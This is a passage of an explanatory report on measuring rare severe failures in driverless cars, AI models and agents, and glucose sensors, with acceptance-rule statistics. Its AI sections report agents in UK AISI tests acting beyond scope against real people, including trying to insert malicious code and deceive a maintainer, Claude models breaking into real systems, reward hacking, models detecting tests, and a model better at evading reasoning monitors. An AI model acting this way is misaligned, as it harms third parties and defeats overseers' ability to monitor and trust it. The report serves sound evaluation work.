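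One of the later incidents had a different cause, a wrong answer from a member of staff who advises the cars remotely. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. A certifier therefore has to assess the remote staff and the information they see, as well as the car.

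Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six entries in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed in late June. Its cars then entered closed freeway lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November, according to an account of the new filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Three of these entries came after the company tightened its restrictions on 6 November. None of the eleven caused a collision. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

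*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed lanes and one for police hand signals, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in May, when a car stopped correctly for an officer directing traffic, lost sight of him behind passing vehicles, drove on and hit another vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

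### How a good average and a recall can both be right

A car that fails to stop for a school bus but hits no one adds to the miles driven and not to the crash count. If one of these failures had killed a child, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and its reduction in serious crashes would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

Suppose, for example, that a driverless taxi meets a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles and illegally passes 1% of them, and that one illegal pass in a thousand seriously injures a child. Over a million miles, the taxi meets 20 buses and has a 0.02% chance of injuring a child this way. The human benchmark for all serious crashes is about a thousand times higher. A school district would still want to know that the taxi illegally passes one bus in a hundred, and how that compares with human drivers. Calculating that rate requires counting the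 stopped buses the taxi meets, rather than the miles it drives. In its filing, Waymo says its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but it gives no rates.

The freeway failures fall outside both crash comparisons, so neither result shows that the cars are safe around a closed freeway lane. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate one, and the IIHS study excludes freeways because Waymo made no driverless trips on them before 2025. The IIHS data also end eight months before the software release that caused the school-bus fault. Waymo's own record pools miles from many software versions, so a fault introduced by one update is averaged with the years before it. Waymo replies that separating the miles by version would make the results less precise, and that it tests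 each release separately before using it.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by a "single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. He is right that one crash is weak evidence of a fleet's crash rate. But when seven cars drive into construction zones on the same day, the incidents point to a shared software fault that can recur in similar conditions, even though seven incidents are too few to change the average.

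### Roads, speeds and the choice of human drivers

Critics also question whether Waymo's cars and human drivers face similar conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Severe injuries are less likely on slower roads, so part of Waymo's lower injury rate could come from where it drives. Nobody can calculate how much, because mileage by speed limit is not available for either group.

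Other differences may bias the comparison against Waymo. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night, when human crash rates are higher, a benchmark averaged over the whole day makes them look less safe than they are. Waymo's adjustment for location accounts for some differences in road type but not for time of day. It cannot account for snow, which is rare in all the cities where Waymo operates.

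The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car "safe", and that it would also be legitimate to compare the car with how well a person could drive. They use the average because it reflects how people actually drive and because the data exist, whereas no one records the miles that sober, attentive people drive. A later section discusses whether matching the average driver is enough. The age of the human drivers' cars seems to affect the comparison less. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people in the newest cars.

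Waymo also answers the objection that empty cars have nobody to injure. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. This supports the overall result but doesn't remove the bias from the injury figure. Teoh and colleagues also worry that robotaxis could add traffic, cancelling some of the benefit. Waymo says that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. Its own figures imply a wider margin, since a net increase would require its cars to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

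### Missing mileage from other companies

The results apply to one company. Of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 50 involved cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 involved cars from Zoox. Neither company publishes its full mileage, and no national rule requires it, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Cruise's cars had 41 crashes without a driver on board, which would be an excellent record over 100 million miles but a terrible one over a million.

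A company with a low crash rate has more reason to publish its mileage than one with a high rate, so the published figures probably make driverless cars in general look safer than they are. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a woman in 2023 after another vehicle threw her into its path. Each crash helped end its company's programme, and neither appears in any driverless crash rate that a buyer could compare with Waymo's.

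David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the present data are inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to keep one record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and require every operator to report its mileage each month by location and by whether a person was supervising.

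## Measuring rare failures of AI models and agents in use

Popular chatbots accumulate exposure much faster than driverless cars. A service that answers a billion queries a day takes about six and a half hours to answer as many queries as Waymo's taxis have driven miles in total. With that much use, a developer can observe failures that happen once in a million queries. But it is hard to recognise those failures among all the other queries, and to test a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

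### Small rates at large scale

At a billion queries a day, a severe failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 severe failures a day. A person who sends ten queries a day to the same service has about a 0.4% chance of experiencing one in a year. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use can reasonably consider only their own risk, but a regulator or the company that runs the service has to consider the daily total. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by members of the team behind the agent reliability study, argues that autonomous use in critical areas will probably need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Even at 99.999%, a billion tasks a day would include 10,000 failures.

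For agents, the rate also depends on whether the assessor counts actions or tasks. A task can take an agent hundreds of actions. If a task takes 200 actions and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing severe harm, about one task in 5,000 ends in severe harm.

By the rule of three, an assessor needs 3 million queries without a failure to put a 95% upper confidence bound of one in a million on the failure rate. The service that handles a billion queries a day gets that many in about four minutes, but a person or a program still has to judge all 3 million answers.

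### Published rates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. The Decoder multiplied these shares by roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people a week for the first group and 1.2 million for each of the others. The groups overlap. OpenAI made the estimates with its own detection system and published percentages without the counts behind them, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval. It warned that the figures might change significantly as its methods improved.

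These shares measure how many users were in distress, and many of those users may have received good answers. The best published rates of model failures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at OpenAI, sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, judged the last answer in each conversation against 20 categories of misbehaviour. All figures in the table are per 100,000.

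| Subject | Weekly users with signs, October 2025 | Messages with signs, October 2025 | GPT-5.4 answers judged harmful, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 70 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 150 | 50 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 150 | 30 | 32.1 |

Dividing the last column by the one before it does not show how often the model fails a person in distress, because the two studies used different definitions and covered different months and models. The result for suicide and self-harm, about 7%, looks plausible, but the result for emotional reliance is 107%, which is impossible. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

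The rate of 3.7 per 100,000 (95% interval roughly 2.4 to 5.4) corresponds to about 26 answers. At a billion answers a day, it would mean about 37,000 unsafe answers on self-harm daily. The category covers any "unsafe assistance", so a careless phrase may count the same as dangerous advice.

### Rates in system cards

When developers release a model, they publish a system card that describes its tests and risks. Some claims in these cards lack a part that a reliability claim needs. In the summary of its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low". A buyer cannot compare "low" with a threshold.

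OpenAI reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That ratio doesn't show whether the counts were, for example, 5 and 10 or 500 and 1,000. Chance could easily produce the first difference but not the second, and the second pair implies failure rates a hundred times higher.

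Most public safety data still comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. That gap is far too wide to be due to chance, but the 0.8% is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If it came from one case in 125 runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 3.7%, but if it came from 80 cases in 10,000, the bound would be just under 1%. The scenarios also give models an opportunity to cheat, so neither figure is the rate in ordinary use.

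### Unauthorised actions in the UK institute's tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

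Ten of the 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. This pooled figure hides large differences between models. AISI attributed 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
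| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The intervals understate the uncertainty because the runs were not independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions belonged to one line of activity.

Several conditions made the test unlike ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But the faulty prompts do not explain every case, because an agent acted this way even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

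AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A certifier could treat the result as a scenario test, which gives a failure rate for one dangerous situation, not for ordinary use. AISI described the safety margin as narrow in several cases, so the incident would count as a failure on aviation's severity scale even though nobody was harmed.

### The choice of denominator

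Anthropic's search for similar incidents produced two very different rates. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a fourth because the search that assembled the transcripts had left out some tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap while preparing transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

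Three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, roughly 2,600 times lower. The second denominator includes many transcripts from other tests and from training, where the model may have had no chance to do this kind of harm. The right denominator for this failure is the number of runs in which a model had a cybersecurity task and, through a configuration mistake, a live connection. The wide search is still evidence that the problem was confined to those conditions, provided the scan could recognise an incident.

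### Errors of automated judges

Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so developers use programs to screen them. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and an automated judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000. In a million answers there are 10 failures and about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of the flags are false. An assessor who reported the share of flagged answers as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about 100. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

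In general, if p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = s·p + f·(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

The correction works well for common failures but not for rare ones, which require a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate f. To measure f, the assessor might have people check 100,000 safe answers. They would find about 100 false alarms, give or take 20. That uncertainty of about 20 per 100,000 is far too large to detect the example's failure rate of 1 per 100,000.

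People can instead review every flagged answer. A million answers would need about 1,010 reviews, which a small team can finish in a few days. The largest searches produce too many flags for this. The first stage of Anthropic's wide scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude do the second stage. Because Claude models were both the subject of the search and the reviewer, a weakness they share could make the reviewer miss the same kind of incident each time.

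Missed failures make the count too low, and reviewing only the flagged answers cannot reveal them. If the judge in the example catches only half of the failures, five of the ten are among almost a million unflagged answers, and a random check of 10,000 of those has about a 5% chance of finding any of them. Measuring what the judge misses takes much less work if known failures are planted among the answers, although a planted failure may be easier to spot than a real one.

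A judge's errors also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose an update cuts the true failure rate from 10 to 1 per 100,000, and the judge adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 both before and after the update. The measured rate falls from 20 to 11, so a 90% improvement looks like 45%. The same false alarms would make a tenfold increase, from 1 to 10, look like less than a doubling.

An automated judge can be no more accurate than the definition of failure it applies, and human experts don't always agree on what counts as a failure. When clinicians rated model answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

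### Models that recognise a test

A model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model fails severely in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured failure rate will be about 0.11%, about a ninth of the rate in real tasks.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it which were tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real use. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test when asked does not prove that a model changes its behaviour. But in tests designed to catch models scheming against their operators, the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering mentioned a test in about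 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model that believes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is in normal use, or actually become more dangerous. An agent that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access when they broke into real systems. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents in its incident believed they were in a fictional scenario.

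Some safety tests are further from real use because they only ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that such a test presents a short description with a few possible answers, while an agent at work acts through tools and receives a stream of emails, files and messages in which the relevant facts may never be stated outright. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and that only experiments can settle whether answers predict actions.

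### Replaying real conversations

One way to reduce both problems is to build the test from real use. In their method, deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and automated judges count the known kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same judges to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the simulation's forecast. Because the test consists of real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, about the same share as for real use.

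The team tried the method on three successive releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a harmful kind of answer changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing test in 7. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, the replay was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

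Most forecasts of the rates themselves were within a factor of two to five. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the replay came closer than assuming the previous model's rate, but on average it was no better. It did better where rates had changed a lot, which is where a certifier most needs a forecast. In 8 of the 11 categories of harmful content, the forecast was below the rate later seen in use, by a factor of up to 3.5.

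The largest forecasting error was for a minor fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the mismatch it thinks was mainly responsible, but another mismatch could affect the forecast for a more dangerous fault.

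These accuracy figures compare one automated count with another. The same judges scored both the forecast and the outcome, so any kind of failure they consistently missed would be absent from both, and the forecast for it would look perfect.

The method is also unlikely to detect the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, yet a service with a billion daily conversations would have about 100 a day. The audit for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. The researchers assume that, in a sample of 700,000 conversations, it will catch any kind that appears at least ten times, but a new kind that happened once in 100,000 answers would probably appear less often than that. For failures this rare, they suggest importance sampling.

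### Agents and outside auditors

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. They showed another model one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A stronger model might still notice differences that this one missed.

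Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of them, which gave them a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that happens three times in 100,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely related to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool returned. An independent auditor can therefore use public chats to get a rough idea of a chatbot's common faults, but not of an agent's.

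### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real use avoids the artificiality of tests, but it finds failures only once they are under way. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to monitor all external use in which the model operates tools, which it said takes significant computing power. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem here too. If customers ran 10 million agent tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would have to review 10,000 false alarms a day, or the system would have to interrupt 10,000 harmless tasks.

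OpenAI's monitoring also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which can reveal an intention that the final answer conceals. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the card that thezvi quotes. If a monitor catches 80% of failures in one model and 40% in the next, flags per million tasks will halve even if the failure rate stays the same. A certifier who compares monitoring records from two versions therefore needs to measure, for each version, the share of planted failures that the monitor catches.

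## Writing an acceptance rule that limits severe errors

An acceptance rule is the written test that a system's results must pass for approval. Its writer has to decide which errors to limit separately from the average, as US regulators have done for the glucose sensors that send readings to automated insulin pumps.

### The US rule for glucose sensors

People with diabetes can wear a sensor that estimates their blood glucose every few minutes. Some sensors send their readings to a pump that adjusts the wearer's insulin, which lowers glucose. If the sensor reads high when the true level is low, the pump can deliver a dose that leaves the wearer unconscious or kills them. If the sensor reads low when the true level is high, the wearer may get too little insulin.

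In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first integrated continuous glucose monitor, Dexcom's G6, and wrote a rule for later ones. It published the rule in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The maker compares the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The rule defines bands of allowed error but sets no limit on average error. For each band, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of readings inside it must exceed a set percentage, which is the same as putting an upper bound on the share outside.

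The table gives the limits for adults and the G6's results. The results are from FDA's decision summary, which the medical-software firm Innolitics republishes. Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and a level below 70 is low.

| Sensor reading | Allowed error | Lower bound must exceed | G6: share inside | G6: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | 85% | 88.5% | 85.4% |
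| Below 70 | 40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | 70% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| 70 to 180 | 40% | 99% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Above 180 | 15% | 80% | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Above 180 | 40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| All readings | 20% | 87% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

Four more requirements cover errors that could make a pump do the opposite of what the wearer needs. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, no laboratory value may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies to the reverse error.

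Averaged over all adult readings, the G6's error was about 9.9%. (The 9.6% also in FDA's summary is the average difference between two sensors worn by the same person, which could be small even if both were wrong.) Suppose a rival sensor were off by 5% on 98% of its mid-range readings, and on the other 2% showed 150 when the true level was 50. Its average error in that range would be 8.9%, lower than the G6's 10.9%. It would still fail, because only 98% of its readings would be within 40% of the true level.

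Separate limits for each range also stop a maker from choosing easy test conditions. The G6's average error was 13.8% for readings below 54 and 7.1% for readings above 250, so the same sensor could look nearly twice as accurate depending on which readings a study included. Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues (2024), in *Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy*, warn that some studies of sensors without this FDA status make the average error look lower than it would be in ordinary use.

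### Two bad readings a day

The G6 produces a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. If a wearer's glucose stayed in the middle range and errors were evenly spread, the 0.7% of readings outside the 40% band would come to about two a day. According to FDA's summary, users should go by the trend and several readings in a row, so an isolated bad reading may do little harm.

A long run of bad readings is more dangerous than isolated ones, and the 0.7% figure (about 66 of 9,453 readings) doesn't show whether the errors came in runs. Staff typically took blood every 15 minutes during clinic sessions of up to 12 hours, so one faulty sensor could have produced all 66 errors in two sessions.

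The confidence bounds seem to allow for some of this. For the 15% band in the middle range, the G6's lower bound is 2.7 points below the observed share. It would be only 0.7 points below if the 9,453 readings were independent. About 700 independent readings would give a gap of 2.7 points, which suggests that Dexcom treated readings from the same person as related.

### Errors that the rule lets through

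The ban on opposite readings applies only when either the sensor or the laboratory reads below 70 and the other reads above 180. If the sensor shows 110 when the true level is 50, the error counts only towards the 1% allowance. In about 15 of the adults' 3,782 readings between 81 and 120, the true level was between 40 and 60.

The rule also sets no limit on missed alarms, although the maker must describe their rate in the labelling. When an adult's glucose fell to 55 or below, a G6 alert set at 55 failed to sound within 15 minutes in 36% of cases. The sensor may have read only slightly too high in some of these cases.

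For children, the rule requires "similar accuracy" to that in adults, or a reason the maker does not need data on children. In the G6 study, 91.0% of children's readings were within 20% of the true level, slightly better than the adults' 89.5%. But when the sensor read below 70, only 93.8% of children's readings were within 40 mg/dL, and the lower bound was 88.8%, far below the 98% required for adults. When it read below 54, about 13 of 90 readings were off by more than 40 mg/dL, and the sensor read 20 mg/dL too low on average.

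The same results can also be grouped by the true level. When a child's glucose was below 54 mg/dL, all 47 readings were within 40 mg/dL of the true level. The sensor therefore tracked real lows fairly well but often reported false ones. The adult limits group results by the sensor's reading, which is what the wearer sees, but a certifier who worries about missed lows also needs them grouped by the true level.

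The ban on opposite readings also makes a sensor more likely to fail the more its maker tests it. Suppose a sensor gives an opposite reading once in every 10,000 low readings, and the readings are independent. It would pass about 83% of the time in a study with 1,920 low readings, as in the G6's, but only about 61% of the time in one with 4,869, as in the later G7's. The rule could avoid this by setting a minimum number of low readings and an upper bound on the rate of opposite readings.

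The clinical study tests a sample of sensors, so it cannot show that every sensor made later will perform as well. Klonoff and colleagues list Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 among the sensors that meet the rule. Abbott (2025) announced in November that some of these sensors could read too low, and traced the fault to one production line that had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026). FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

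The rule requires controls during manufacture and before release but gives no percentages for them. A maker would have to check about 300 sensors from each production line to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one sensor in 100.

### Four kinds of limit

The glucose rule combines several kinds of limit that other fields can use. In the table, L is the loss on one use of the system, and U(…) is the 95% upper confidence bound on the quantity in brackets.

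| Kind of limit | Accept the system if | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | U(share of uses with L above ℓ) ≤ 1 − q | Errors beyond ℓ can be of any size |
| Expected shortfall | U(average L in the worst fraction a) ≤ s | Depends on the largest loss assumed possible |
| Severity class | U(rate of class j) ≤ cⱼ for every class j | The rarest class decides how long the test takes |
| Hard constraint | The forbidden event cannot happen, or did not happen in the test | Can rule out useful functions, or prove little |

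A percentile limit, such as the glucose rule's 40% band, is easy to check because each result is either inside or outside it. But a short test can reject good systems. As with the 99% time horizon, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of passing the shortest test of a 1% limit. A test of about 1,950 results that allows up to 12 failures raises that chance to about 80%, but it requires more than six times as many results.

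A limit on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, also accounts for how bad the errors are. If a system performs 10,000 tasks and no loss exceeds 1 unit, the measured expected shortfall for the worst 1% is at most 1. By the rule of three, however, a much larger loss could happen on up to 3 tasks in 10,000, which is 3% of the worst 1%. If the largest possible loss is 1,000 units, the upper bound on expected shortfall is about 31. If it is 100,000, the bound is about 3,000. The assessor must therefore justify the maximum loss it assumes, which is easier for a pump with a mechanical cap on its dose than for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

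Separate ceilings for each severity class stop an improvement in minor failures from hiding a rise in severe ones. If the ceilings are 1 in 100 for minor failures, 1 in 1,000 for major ones and 1 in 100,000 for severe ones, the assessor needs at least 300, 3,000 and 300,000 trials respectively. Requiring a system to meet every ceiling doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad one, because a system that breaks any ceiling has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that ceiling. But it makes a good system more likely to fail. A system with a 95% chance of meeting each of the seven percentage limits in the glucose rule would meet them all only about 70% of the time if the chances were independent.

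A hard constraint is strongest when engineers build it into the system. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it through its own account, whatever its average score. Aviation's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe is also a constraint on the design. A rule that only requires no severe failures during the test is much weaker, because its strength depends on the length of the test. Both kinds of constraint have to be kept separate from any overall score, as safety was in the Princeton study of agents.

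### Choosing a setting with a guaranteed limit

Many systems have a setting that trades convenience for safety. Suppose a program gives each medical scan a suspicion score and refers scans above a threshold to a radiologist. If the threshold is lowered, the program misses fewer tumours but the radiologist reads more scans. With statistical risk control, an assessor uses labelled examples to choose a setting that keeps a specified risk, here the share of tumours missed, below a limit.

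One version works as follows:

1. Fix the limit at 1% and the confidence at 95%, and list the possible thresholds from the most cautious to the least.
2. Collect scans with known tumours that the developer did not use to train the program.
3. Starting with the most cautious threshold, calculate the upper bound on the miss rate. If it is at most 1%, move to the next threshold.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

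With 299 tumour scans, the procedure chooses the highest threshold at which the program still refers all of them. With 628 scans, it can accept two misses. In at most 5% of uses, the procedure will choose a threshold with a true miss rate above 1%. This limit depends on testing the thresholds in order, because the procedure can then go wrong only by passing the first threshold that is truly too high, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If a developer instead tried 50 thresholds and chose any that passed, the simplest correction would allow each only a 0.1% chance of passing wrongly. Even a test with no misses would then need at least 688 scans.

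Another version, called conformal risk control, needs fewer examples but gives a weaker guarantee. It chooses the least cautious setting at which

(n · R + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit,

where n is the number of examples, R is the average loss on them and B is the largest possible loss. The loss must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. For missed tumours B is 1, so a 1% limit needs only 99 scans with no misses. The 1% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. With 99 scans and a finely graded score, the chosen threshold would have a true miss rate above 1% about 37% of the time. A certifier who has to judge one particular system should ask for the first version.

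Both guarantees assume that the examples come from the same mix of cases as future use, the labels are correct, and nobody changes the program afterwards. They apply only to the overall rate, so a hospital would need a separate limit, and enough scans, for children or any other group in which the program might do worse.

Neither version makes rare failures easier to measure, and the first still needs as many examples as the rule of three requires. Either may also lead to a setting that is safe but useless, such as one that refers every scan, so a buyer should ask how much work the chosen setting leaves for people.

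### Fixing the limit before the test

The FDA set the percentages in the glucose rule and left manufacturers to prove that their sensors met them. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a similar division of labour for AI systems in general. They argue that the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework require developers to control risk but don't specify an acceptable failure rate.

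In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation the system must tolerate, ε. In the second stage, the developer tests the system, and it passes only if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most δ. Anyone can repeat the test with the same δ and ε, and the developer must repeat it after a significant update. The authority therefore has to make the value judgement publicly, before it sees the results.

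To test an image-recognition network, the tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly altered copies, and records, for each copy, the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, a curve fitted to them gives the probability that an altered copy will cause a failure. The tester repeats this for other images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

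Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They set δ at one failure in a billion hours, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ,

where ωᵢ is how often condition i occurs. This is a useful way to divide an overall limit among known dangers. But they describe only how the test would run, and report no images tested or failure rates measured.

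The test could not realistically support a limit that low. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that works for any bounded quantity:

margin = √(ln(1/a) / 2n),

where a is the accepted chance of error. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n would have to be about 2.3 billion billion images, compared with about 4.6 billion clean trials for counting failures directly.

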